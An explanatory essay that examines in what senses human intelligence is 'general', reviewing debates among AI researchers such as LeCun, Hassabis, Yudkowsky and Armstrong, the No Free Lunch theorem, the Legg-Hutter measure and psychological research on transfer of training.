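# How general human intelligence is, and what that means for AI forecasts

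## What does it mean to call an intelligence general?

General intelligence is the ability of a single mind to deal with many different kinds of problem. Psychologists took up the term with the first mental tests of the early twentieth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it for what many of them hope to build. Both fields take humans as the model. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and forecasts of when AI will become dangerous often use "human-level" as the threshold. Whether that threshold is the right one depends on how general human intelligence is, which in turn depends on what "general" means.

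People who ask whether a person's mind is general may be asking any of five different things, so the question has five reasonable answers. Suppose the person is a fifty-year-old surgeon who removes gall bladders for a living. She also drives, cooks and argues with the tax office, and she took up chess eight years ago and now beats most of her club. A free chess program on her phone beats her every time, and it would beat the world champion too.

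### Five senses of the word

*Breadth* is the range of tasks that a person or system can already do. The surgeon has a lot of it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes human intelligence this way, as the kind that allows people to "cook, read, argue, do mathematics, and enjoy a movie". Breadth is easy to measure with a list of tasks, but the score depends heavily on who chose the tasks.

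*Adaptability* is the range of new tasks that a person or system can learn, and how quickly. The surgeon could not play chess eight years ago, and she learned without anyone redesigning her. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence in this sense, as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into new skills. Chollet distrusts skill alone as a measure because developers can produce it with enough hand-written rules or training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she learns well, because no one is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same about a machine.

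*Transfer* is improvement that carries over from a task someone has practised to one they have not. Near transfer reaches similar tasks. For example, a surgeon who has spent years stitching bowel should learn to stitch blood vessels quickly. Far transfer reaches weakly related tasks, as it would if those years of surgery also made her better at chess. Transfer is different from adaptability, which is the ability to learn new tasks. A person might be able to learn chess, French and sailing even if learning one didn't help with the others.

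The *general factor*, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that captures most of what scores on different mental tests have in common. To find it, a psychologist has to give many tests to many people and check whether those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, so testing the surgeon alone would never reveal it. *g* describes how people differ, and the surgeon has only a position on that scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) presents it as somewhat surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence in machines largely without referring to the older research on *g*.

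*Universality* is the ability, in principle, to handle every computable task or environment, where "computable" means that some program could do it given enough time and memory. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the best-known formal version. It scores an agent on how well it achieves its goals across all computable environments. Simpler environments count for more, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains. Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) sets a different but equally demanding standard, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. The surgeon does not meet this standard, because AI programs can estimate a person's age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, which Yampolskiy lists among the skills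 an unaided human is unlikely ever to acquire.

### Having one sense and lacking another

A newborn child has almost no breadth but enormous adaptability. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, is closer to the reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests that psychologists use on people and gave it full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to go on learning from recent experience. The model could still work out an unfamiliar rule within a single conversation, so it had some adaptability, but what it learned did not accumulate, whereas the surgeon's chess learning built up over eight years.

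A laptop with an empty disk is universal, if we ignore its memory limits, because it could do any computable task with the right program, but it can't do any of those tasks until someone installs a program.

Of these meanings, the general factor is the easiest to separate from the others. Suppose we time a thousand pocket calculators, which differ only in the speed of their chips, at addition, division and square roots. The faster ones will do better on every test, so a single factor will account for nearly all the differences in score, even though none of the calculators can learn anything. Chollet makes a related point about athletes. We would expect people who run well to swim and throw well too, which gives a general factor of physical fitness, but even the fittest of them would die on the surface of Venus.

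So evidence about one sense of "general" is weak evidence about the others. Test scores can correlate strongly even if there are things people cannot learn, and people may be able to learn a new skill from scratch even if the skills they already have don't transfer to it.

### Yudkowsky and Armstrong on people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has argued for two decades that advanced AI threatens human survival, describes people as "not perfectly general". They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the simpler task. But he thinks they are general enough to master fields they did not evolve for, such as special relativity and skyscraper construction. He contrasts people with other animals, such as bees, which are born able to build hives, and beavers, which are born able to build dams. A person can look at both and imagine a giant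 dam with a honeycomb inside it. Chimpanzees do not do this, though they share about 95% of our DNA and have brains a third the size of ours.

To call an intelligence general, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to make a claim about its adaptability. He sets *g* aside because a person who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds fly, not why some pigeons fly better than others. He also separates generality from human-level performance. Evolution gave people specialized abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind without those abilities might be weaker than a human overall and still learn a very wide range of things.

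Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on the risks of AI, took the opposing view in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*: "humans are very far from being general intelligences". He wrote that people can solve many problems presented in formats that suit human learning, but would be pretty hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine (an abstract model of a computer) will do next. Armstrong called *g* a misnomer, because the correlation between human abilities does not show that humans are intelligent across all domains. He allowed that people with computers, and people in organisations, come closer to generality than individuals do.

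A reader of the post objected that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for the test, because a test that every possible physical mind fails cannot distinguish a person from a bee. The reader also pointed out that people had specialised in chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields before evolution could produce an instinct for any of them. Armstrong granted that humans are extremely successful, but maintained that they rank low on every measure of intelligence that does not take humans as its standard.

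Much of this is a disagreement about the yardstick. Yudkowsky compares people with chimpanzees and Armstrong compares them with the space of all programs, and both can be correct. (The computer scientist Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, fell out in public over the same ambiguity in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.)

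A factual disagreement remains even after we settle how to measure generality. Yudkowsky thinks that tasks which look different, such as building ships and fighting with spears, share much of their underlying mental work, so a mind that improves at the shared part improves at all of them. Armstrong suspected that people have a collection of specialised parts whose quality happens to be correlated, and that AI systems need not show the same correlation. An AI that is very good at one hard task is probably close to being good at many others if Yudkowsky is right, but it may be far from that if Armstrong is.

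### AGI, narrow AI and superhuman performance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth or adaptability of people. Breadth and adaptability are different properties, and the ambiguity about which is meant causes a good deal of trouble. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems usable wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book used the term for systems that learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created.

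The definitions have multiplied since. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) sorts them by whether the machine must do tasks or learn them, and by which tasks count. The table applies the five senses to some common targets, including two that go by names other than AGI.

| Target | Source | Main sense | Human comparison |
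|---|---|---|---|
| Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Breadth | One educated person |
| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Breadth | Workers in most jobs |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Surveys of AI researchers ("high-level machine intelligence") | Breadth | Workers in every job |
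| Acquire new skills efficiently across the range of human tasks | Chollet | Adaptability | People as learners |
| Achieve goals across all computable environments | Legg and Hutter | Universality | None |

A system can meet one definition of general intelligence and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined three of the most cited recent definitions, one based on levels of performance, one on psychological tests and one on learning new skills, and concluded that they measure three different quantities.

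The choice of humans matters as much as the choice of tasks. *Learning to Play* defines AGI as a machine that can perform any intellectual task that a human can, and no human meets that standard. A surgeon, for example, may be unable to draft a patent or interpret from Mandarin. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only what one educated adult can do, and they expressly exclude the combined skills of all such adults. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report the share of them it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. People use "human-level" for all of these standards, although matching the best person in every field is much harder than matching one person.

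*Narrow AI* handles one clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), defines *superhuman* performance as outperforming 100% of humans. The three grades below it are set at percentiles of skilled adults, with "exceptional" at the 99th, "expert" at the 90th and "competent" at the 50th. The lowest grade, "emerging", means performing as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A system can be both narrow and superhuman, exceeding the best people in one or a few fields while falling short of people in many others. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) repeats Morris's examples: the chess engine Stockfish, the board-game program AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

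Many systems are neither narrow nor general, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace that choice with five degrees of generality. The lowest is mastery of one task, such as a single game. The next four are mastery of a family of related tasks, several different domains, most domains of human thought, and all of them. No individual person would reach the highest degree. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "general-purpose AI" for systems that perform a wide variety of tasks, without specifying how those systems compare with people. They describe such systems as "jagged" because, early in 2026, the leading ones answered expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

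### What forecasters mean by "dangerous"

Forecasters tend to write their thresholds down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction) in May and June 2026. It defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. It also asked about a smaller "major harm event", in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and, assuming rapid AI progress, gave a catastrophe due to AI a 5% chance by the same year. An earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used the looser phrase "extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction".

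A software error in a power grid could cross the lower threshold even if the system at fault were not general at all. Arguments about how general AI must be mostly concern catastrophe on the larger scale, and three of them depend on which sense of "general" is meant. The first is about dates, and whether AI becomes dangerous when it matches people or well before or after that point. The second is about whether benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, should measure what a system can already do or how quickly it learns something new. The third is about whether an AI that is superhuman in only a few fields, and poor at most others, could cause a catastrophe.

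## Could any mind be general in the strict mathematical sense?

Universality is the most demanding of the five senses, and in December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether humans have it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said in *EP20*, a 15 December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is itself highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people are bad at because they can't explore the tree of possible moves fast enough or hold enough of it in memory. A typical position allows about thirty legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player means considering some 810,000 sequences. A computer can do that in under a second,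 which is beyond any person at the board.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reported, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he said that people evolved to hunt and gather, yet they invented chess, science and the 747.

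Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to a report on Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic and that he objected to using "general" as a synonym for "human-level". In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had already said that Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* had called the complaint purely terminological, since LeCun is happy to talk about human-level AI and expects machines to surpass people in every field.

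The disagreement is partly about terminology, but LeCun's argument about evolution and his mathematical argument about how few problems any brain can solve don't depend on word choice.

### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues, including the podcast's co-host Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, set out the evolutionary argument in February 2026. They distinguish two reasons people give for calling humans general: breadth, meaning that an ordinary educated adult can already do many different things, and adaptability, meaning that a person can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They reject both as circular, because we choose the tasks from things that people do and then call people general for being able to do them.

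Goldfeder and colleagues answer the claim about adaptability with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is superb compared with other people but not compared with the best computers, and writing a program that would beat him is no longer particularly hard. So playing chess far better than Carlsen is not a difficult computation, and they conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is merely much better than the rest of us. They attribute this to evolution, which shaped people to survive in the physical world and so made walking feel easy and chess feel hard, although for computers it is the other way round (a contrast known as Moravec's paradox).

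This shows that there is a limit to how well people can play chess. It doesn't show a flaw in their ability to learn it, and nobody's ancestors survived by playing chess. Echolocation, another of the paper's examples, has the same problem. Bats are far better at it than people are, but some blind people have learned to find their way around by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo. Learning to do this at all takes remarkable adaptability.

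### LeCun's count

Suppose a forager sorts mushrooms by three yes-or-no features: whether the cap is red, whether the stem has a ring, and whether the mushroom grows on wood. That makes eight kinds of mushroom (2 × 2 × 2). A complete rule labels each kind poisonous or safe, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Mathematicians call such a rule a Boolean function.

LeCun did the same arithmetic for eyesight. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns from one eye, a number with 301,030 digits. A visual task such as spotting a cat is a rule that assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible visual tasks.

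He then estimated, in a reply to Hassabis on X, how many of these rules a brain could encode. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and if it takes 32 bits to describe each one, 3.2×10^15 bits describe them all. So there are at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different settings of the synapses, and a brain cannot implement more rules than it has settings. The exponent this time has 16 digits. LeCun concluded that people are ridiculously specialised, as he had in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. (In the interview he gives the number of rules as 2^1,000,000, which is really the number of patterns.)

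The arithmetic is right, but it shows very little about people in particular. A human brain that used all of those bits for a table of answers could store any rule about 51 yes-or-no features. A honeybee's brain, with around a billion synapses, could do this for 34 features, and a machine with a million times the memory of a human brain could do it for 71. All three fall far short of a million features, so the count has the same defect as Armstrong's test of predicting random Turing machines, which is that anything made of atoms fails.

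### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose the forager knows whether seven of the eight kinds of mushroom are poisonous or safe. The three red-capped kinds were poisonous and the other four were safe. The eighth kind has a red cap and a ring, and grows on wood. Only two of the 256 rules fit what she knows.

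| Red cap | Ring | On wood | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Safe | Safe |
| No | No | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| No | Yes | No | Safe | Safe |
| No | Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | No | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Yes | No | Yes | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Yes | Yes | No | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Poisonous | Safe |

If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, A and B are equally likely now, and her seven observations give her no information about the eighth mushroom. Likewise, after four observations, 16 rules remain, and any kind she hasn't seen is poisonous under eight of them and safe under the other eight. Averaged over all 256 rules, a forager who expects patterns to continue will therefore do no better on unseen mushrooms than one who expects them to break or one who tosses a coin.

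That is the version of the theorem for learning from examples, which Wolpert published in 1996. The 1997 paper covers search. Averaged over every possible landscape, no method of looking for the highest point beats any other, provided that none of them visits the same spot twice.

Anyone who had seen the first seven mushrooms would rightly refuse to eat the eighth. The theorem depends on treating every rule as equally likely. If every rule really were equally likely, experience would be useless to every animal, and brains would not be worth the energy they use. If the theorem ruled out artificial general intelligence, it would also rule out the general intelligence people have, such as that of the surgeon who took up chess at forty-two.

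The theorem does establish that a learner can beat chance only by favouring some rules over others before the evidence comes in. People certainly do this, and LeCun illustrates it in the AI Podcast interview with a thought experiment in which a baby's optic nerve is cut and its million fibres are reconnected in a random order that then never changes. No information is lost, because each fibre still carries its own dot of the picture. But neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring dots usually belong to the same object. After the scrambling, neighbouring dots would arrive far apart. LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has run the experiment, but his prediction is plausible, and it is much more informative than the count because it identifies one specific assumption about the world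 that is built into the visual system.

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it, and an AI that could do literally anything computable is not feasible. This is a separate argument, because the forager would be just as stuck if she had unlimited energy. It also assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Someone learning to read does not have to divide her effort among all the books she might one day open. Yudkowsky and Armstrong disagreed about how much the tasks people care about overlap in this way, and the theorem doesn't resolve their disagreement.

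### Legg and Hutter's formula

If equal weighting causes the trouble, we could try weighting the tasks unequally. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence does so while still including every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any system that chooses actions in response to what it observes.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward.
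- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that the total in any one of them never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, a quantity known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its results after weighting.

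Simple environments dominate the score because the weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit of program length. An environment that takes a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one millionth. Programs for real environments are much longer, but the ratios work the same way.

The same weighting would help the forager decide. Rule A is "red caps are poisonous", and rule B is "red caps are poisonous, unless they have a ring and grow on wood". If spelling out the exception takes five more bits, rule A counts 32 times as much as rule B, and she should leave the eighth mushroom alone. No Free Lunch no longer applies, because the rules are no longer weighted equally.

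Goldfeder and colleagues mark this definition "not feasible" because no finite system could perform well across such a vast set of environments. That seems to misread the definition, which scores agents by degree. The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so some finite collection of environments accounts for 99% of the total weight, and failing in all the others would barely lower an agent's score. That collection may still be far too large for any real machine to master. Hutter has described AIXI, the agent that would get the highest possible score, but no computer could run it because it would have to consider every possible program, including those that never finish.

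Two other difficulties are more serious. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that generates an environment, so any practical test has to estimate the score. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the score depends on which language someone chooses. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Carlsen would score very high.

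### Do the functions in the count matter?

One reply to LeCun is that his count, like No Free Lunch, weights every function equally, and nearly all functions are patternless. A function is patternless if no description of it is shorter than the full table of its answers. However long the table is, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table. A patternless rule for vision might output yes for a photograph of a cat, no when one dot is changed, and yes again when a second dot is changed, for no reason. It is hard to think of a problem anyone has faced that looks like this.

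There may be a general reason for that. Tomaso Poggio, who studies the theory of learning at MIT, suggests in Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* that efficiently computable behaviour is built from simple functions that each depend on only a few variables. Recognising a face fits this description if the brain finds edges in small patches of the image, combines them into eyes and noses, and then checks how those are arranged. A learner that is good at combining such functions could handle many useful tasks but would fail on almost everything in LeCun's count.

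LeCun argues that human intelligence seems general to us because we only notice the patterns we are equipped to notice. In the AI Podcast interview, he gives the example of a gas in a container. We can measure its pressure and temperature, but these are a tiny part of the information about each molecule's position and speed. We ignore the rest and call it heat, or entropy. He thinks it "very possible" that the molecules' motion has a strong structure that people are not wired to perceive.

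This is a better argument than the count. People do miss some structure, such as the signs of smoking that AI programs find in photographs of the retina. But we can't estimate how much more there is from a few cases like this, or from the count, because it lumps any hidden structure together with vastly more noise.

### Is the brain a Turing machine?

Hassabis replies that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed set of rules, and a suitably designed one can run any program.

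With pencil and paper, a person can follow the steps of any program, and LeCun accepted this in his reply on X. The surgeon could beat the world champion by working through her phone's chess program by hand. But a single core of a modern processor carries out about three billion steps a second. At one step a second, without sleep, she would need some 95 years to reproduce one second of its work, and each move would take her about that long. The ability to follow any program is also not rare. The laptop with an empty disk has it, and so does the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to a few simple rules, which nobody thinks is intelligent.

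Running a program is also much easier than learning one, and Hassabis claimed that the brain could in theory *learn* anything computable. Taken literally, that is false of any learner that a computer could imitate. Suppose the learner has to predict a string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. The string comes from a second program, which contains a copy of the learner, computes the learner's next prediction, and outputs the opposite digit. The string is computable, since a program produces it, but the learner will get every digit wrong no matter how much time, memory or data it has. If the brain is an approximate Turing machine, as Hassabis says, such a string exists for each of us too.

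The example is contrived, like playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who can read your mind. A learner that failed only at such tasks would still be general enough for practical purposes. Hassabis could drop the word "anything" from his claim without weakening it much.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the more practical objection. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but say it would not matter if it were, because people have finite memory, time and attention, and within those limits can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They are surely right that practical limits matter. A chess player can't use a method that takes a century per move, and forecasts about AI concern what systems can do in months or years. But the "tiny sliver" relies on the same count as LeCun's argument. The specialised, adaptable machines that they would like researchers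 to build in place of AGI could also handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't regard that as a reason not to build them.

### Which sense of generality fails?

No person or possible machine has universal intelligence. Hassabis can accept this without giving up much of his position, since he insisted that general and universal intelligence are different.

Neither the count nor the theorems affect breadth, transfer or the general factor. They can be derived without any knowledge of humans, so they contain no information about how many things people can do, whether practising one skill improves another, or how people's test scores correlate.

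Adaptability is the difficult case. No Free Lunch implies that human learning must have limits, because a brain that favours some patterns will do badly where those patterns don't hold, but it doesn't establish where those limits are. People might be able to learn little beyond what a hunter-gatherer needed, or they might be able to learn most of science and engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but if that range is broad enough to include organic chemistry and tax law, it is odd to call it "specialised".

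Both camps care more about adaptability than about universality. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for systems that learn new tasks quickly. In 2026, when The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* compared LeCun's views with Hassabis's, LeCun still saw intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training. Hassabis's best evidence, the invention of chess and the 747, is also about adaptability, because it shows people doing things that nobody had done before. However, the 747 took thousands of engineers, none of whom could have built it alone.

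## Does practice in one skill improve others?

The engineers who built the 747 had each spent years learning a trade. That training may have made them better only at the trade, or also at unrelated things, such as chess or French. Nineteenth-century schoolmasters were confident that skills transfer in this way. They taught Latin and geometry partly because they believed hard subjects strengthen the whole mind.

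In 1901 two American psychologists, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, reported experiments that undermined the belief that practice in one skill improves others. In one of them, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the right answer after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses they had become much better at rectangles, but all but one had improved less at other shapes. The exception had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it, which helps with any shape.

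Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one task improves another only where the two have elements in common. According to this *common-elements theory*, addition helps with multiplication because multiplication is largely addition, and Latin helps with French because many of the words are related, but Latin should not help with calculus.

The theory is vague about what counts as an element. In 1908 Charles Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target, after teaching some of them how water bends light. The lesson made little difference at first, but when Judd changed the target's depth, the boys who knew the principle adjusted much better. If an abstract principle can be a common element, almost any two tasks have one, and the theory is hard to refute. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises another difficulty. If transfer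 depends on shared elements, it should be equally strong in both directions, but in some experiments training on task A helped with task B more than training on B helped with A.

### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave 50 students, without any help, a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour that no surgeon can remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only four students (8%) found it.

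Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and the mines go off only under a large force. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so they all arrive together. The tumour problem has the same solution as this story, but the two have almost nothing else in common.

In one experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including this one, for what they thought was a memory test. After a short break, they tried the tumour problem.

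- Twelve of them read that one of the stories might give them a hint. Eleven (92%) found the solution.
- The other fifteen got no such hint. Three (20%) found the solution, and two of those three gave only part of it and said they had not thought of using the stories.

Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. The hint did not tell students which story to use or how it applied, so most of those who failed without it probably had the knowledge they needed and could have applied it to a new subject. They had not realised that a war story was relevant to medicine. Even among students who had spent ten minutes on the tumour problem before reading the story, only 35% solved it straight afterwards.

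The experiments used small groups and a single problem, but the pattern held up. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments from 1980 and 1983 (summarised in Pedone, 2001), about 10% of people solved the problem without reading a story, about 30% solved it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint.

So people can apply an idea from one field to a very different one, but they usually need someone to tell them to look for it. The hint also made the search easier than usual, because the students had only three stories to check. A surgeon with an unfamiliar problem has fifty years of memories, and Gick and Holyoak point out that almost any of them might hold a useful analogy.

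### How far is far?

Warfare and medicine are very different subjects, but the students' two tasks were close in other respects. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), argued that a century of debate about far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing different things. They proposed nine dimensions for describing any case of transfer. Six concern the context, and the table applies those six to the fortress experiment.

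| Dimension | What may change | From fortress to tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | The subject | Far: warfare to medicine |
| Physical context | The place | Near: the same session in the same setting |
| Temporal context | The time that has passed | Near: a few minutes |
| Functional context | The purpose | Fairly near: a memory test, then a problem, both set by psychologists |
| Social context | Working alone or with others | Near: each student filled in a booklet |
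| Modality | Reading, speaking, handling objects | Near: both in writing |

The other three dimensions concern what a person transfers: the kind of skill (a fixed routine or a general principle), the kind of improvement (such as speed or accuracy), and how much the person has to remember unaided. Gick and Holyoak's hint changed only the last of these, and it raised the success rate from 20% to 92%.

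Barnett and Ceci concluded that looking for a single number for the size of far transfer is "misguided," but other researchers have estimated one and found it close to zero.

### Brain training, music and chess

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it, as in mental arithmetic. In a common training exercise, a person watches a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter shown two steps earlier. People with good working memories tend to reason well, so if exercises like this increased working memory itself, many other abilities should improve.

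Sala, Aksayli and colleagues tested this in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), a meta-analysis of meta-analyses. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, and theirs combined fourteen of those averages, covering 1,555 measured effects and 21,968 participants. Four measured near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks, and four measured far transfer from the same kind of training to tests of reasoning, language or mental speed. The other six measured far transfer from music lessons, chess lessons, three kinds of video-game training, and games that combine mental tasks with exercise.

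Each effect is how much more the trained group improved than a control group, in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.30 would be 4.5 points.

| | No corrections | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
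| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer survives both corrections, and far transfer does not.

**Active controls.** Suppose a trained group's average on a reasoning test rises from 100 to 106, while a control group that did nothing rises from 100 to 103. The control group improved because its members were taking the test for the second time. The trained group's other three points may come from the training, or its members may have tried harder because they expected to improve. An active control group spends the same number of hours on another demanding task that its members believe is useful. If that group also reaches 106, the training itself did not contribute to the gain.

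The measured benefit of training can depend heavily on what the control group does. *Cognitive training*, by Gobet and Sala, discusses a laboratory in Padua that ran more than ten studies of one memory exercise for older adults and found medium to large benefits in nearly all of them. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives. When another team compared the same exercise with a demanding visual-search task, they found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer.

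Au and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the type of control group makes little difference, because active and passive groups perform about equally well. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once, left out everything published after 2016, and mixed near with far transfer. The last point seems the most important, because expectations also made little difference to near transfer in Sala's analyses, so mixing the two would hide an effect on far transfer.

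Journals are more likely to publish positive results, which is known as publication bias, and the typical study in this field had only about 20 people in each group. In a simple comparison of two groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If a training programme has no effect, about one study in forty will still find a significant benefit by chance, and that benefit will be large. If only those studies are published, the programme will look very effective.

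To correct for this, a statistician can check whether small studies report bigger effects than large ones. If they do, the statistician can fit a line through the results and estimate what a study with no sampling error would have found. Sala and colleagues used several methods of this kind. When their main test showed no clear effect, they generally took whichever estimate was closest to zero.

That rule could raise results as well as lower them. For action video games, one method gave −0.43, which would mean that playing them does considerable harm, and the rule replaced it with −0.01. But the rule also made the programmes look more alike than they were. The variance among the ten final averages is about a twentieth of what chance alone should produce, so they aren't good evidence that every programme has exactly the same effect.

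The figures for active controls without the publication-bias correction avoid this problem and are still very small. Sala and colleagues pooled all the individual studies with active controls and found an average far-transfer effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). Even the top of that range is about one IQ point. Chess is the least certain case, because just three of its studies had active controls.

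Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near transfer reflects better memory, because if working memory itself had improved, reasoning should have improved too. They think it more likely that people learned how to do a certain type of memory task, as the common-elements theory predicts.

### Exceptions to the null result

Music is the strongest candidate for an exception. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyzes the data from a 2020 meta-analysis in which Sala and Gobet found no benefit from music lessons once they counted only studies with active controls or random assignment. It reports an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, or about 3.5 IQ points. Its objection is that Sala and Gobet excluded near transfer for the children who studied music but not for the control groups. If the controls do language exercises and then take a language test, they benefit from near transfer,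 and music lessons look worse by comparison. The criticism is fair, and it exposes a general weakness of active controls, since the control task may train the skill being tested. The effect is still small, though, and falls far short of showing that music makes children more intelligent.

Research from 2026 has given mixed results:

- *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a meta-analysis from October, looked at people with mild cognitive impairment. Lasting far transfer averaged 0.02 across five trials with 397 participants. The confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.29, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.
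- *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* found that older adults who practised several mental skills, including switching between tasks and holding back impulses, became better than active controls at remembering to do things later, such as taking medicine after breakfast. People who trained only their working memory improved less widely.
- *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* gave 29 children six training sessions and compared them with two control groups of 30. The trained children improved at exact calculation but made no specific gains in estimation.

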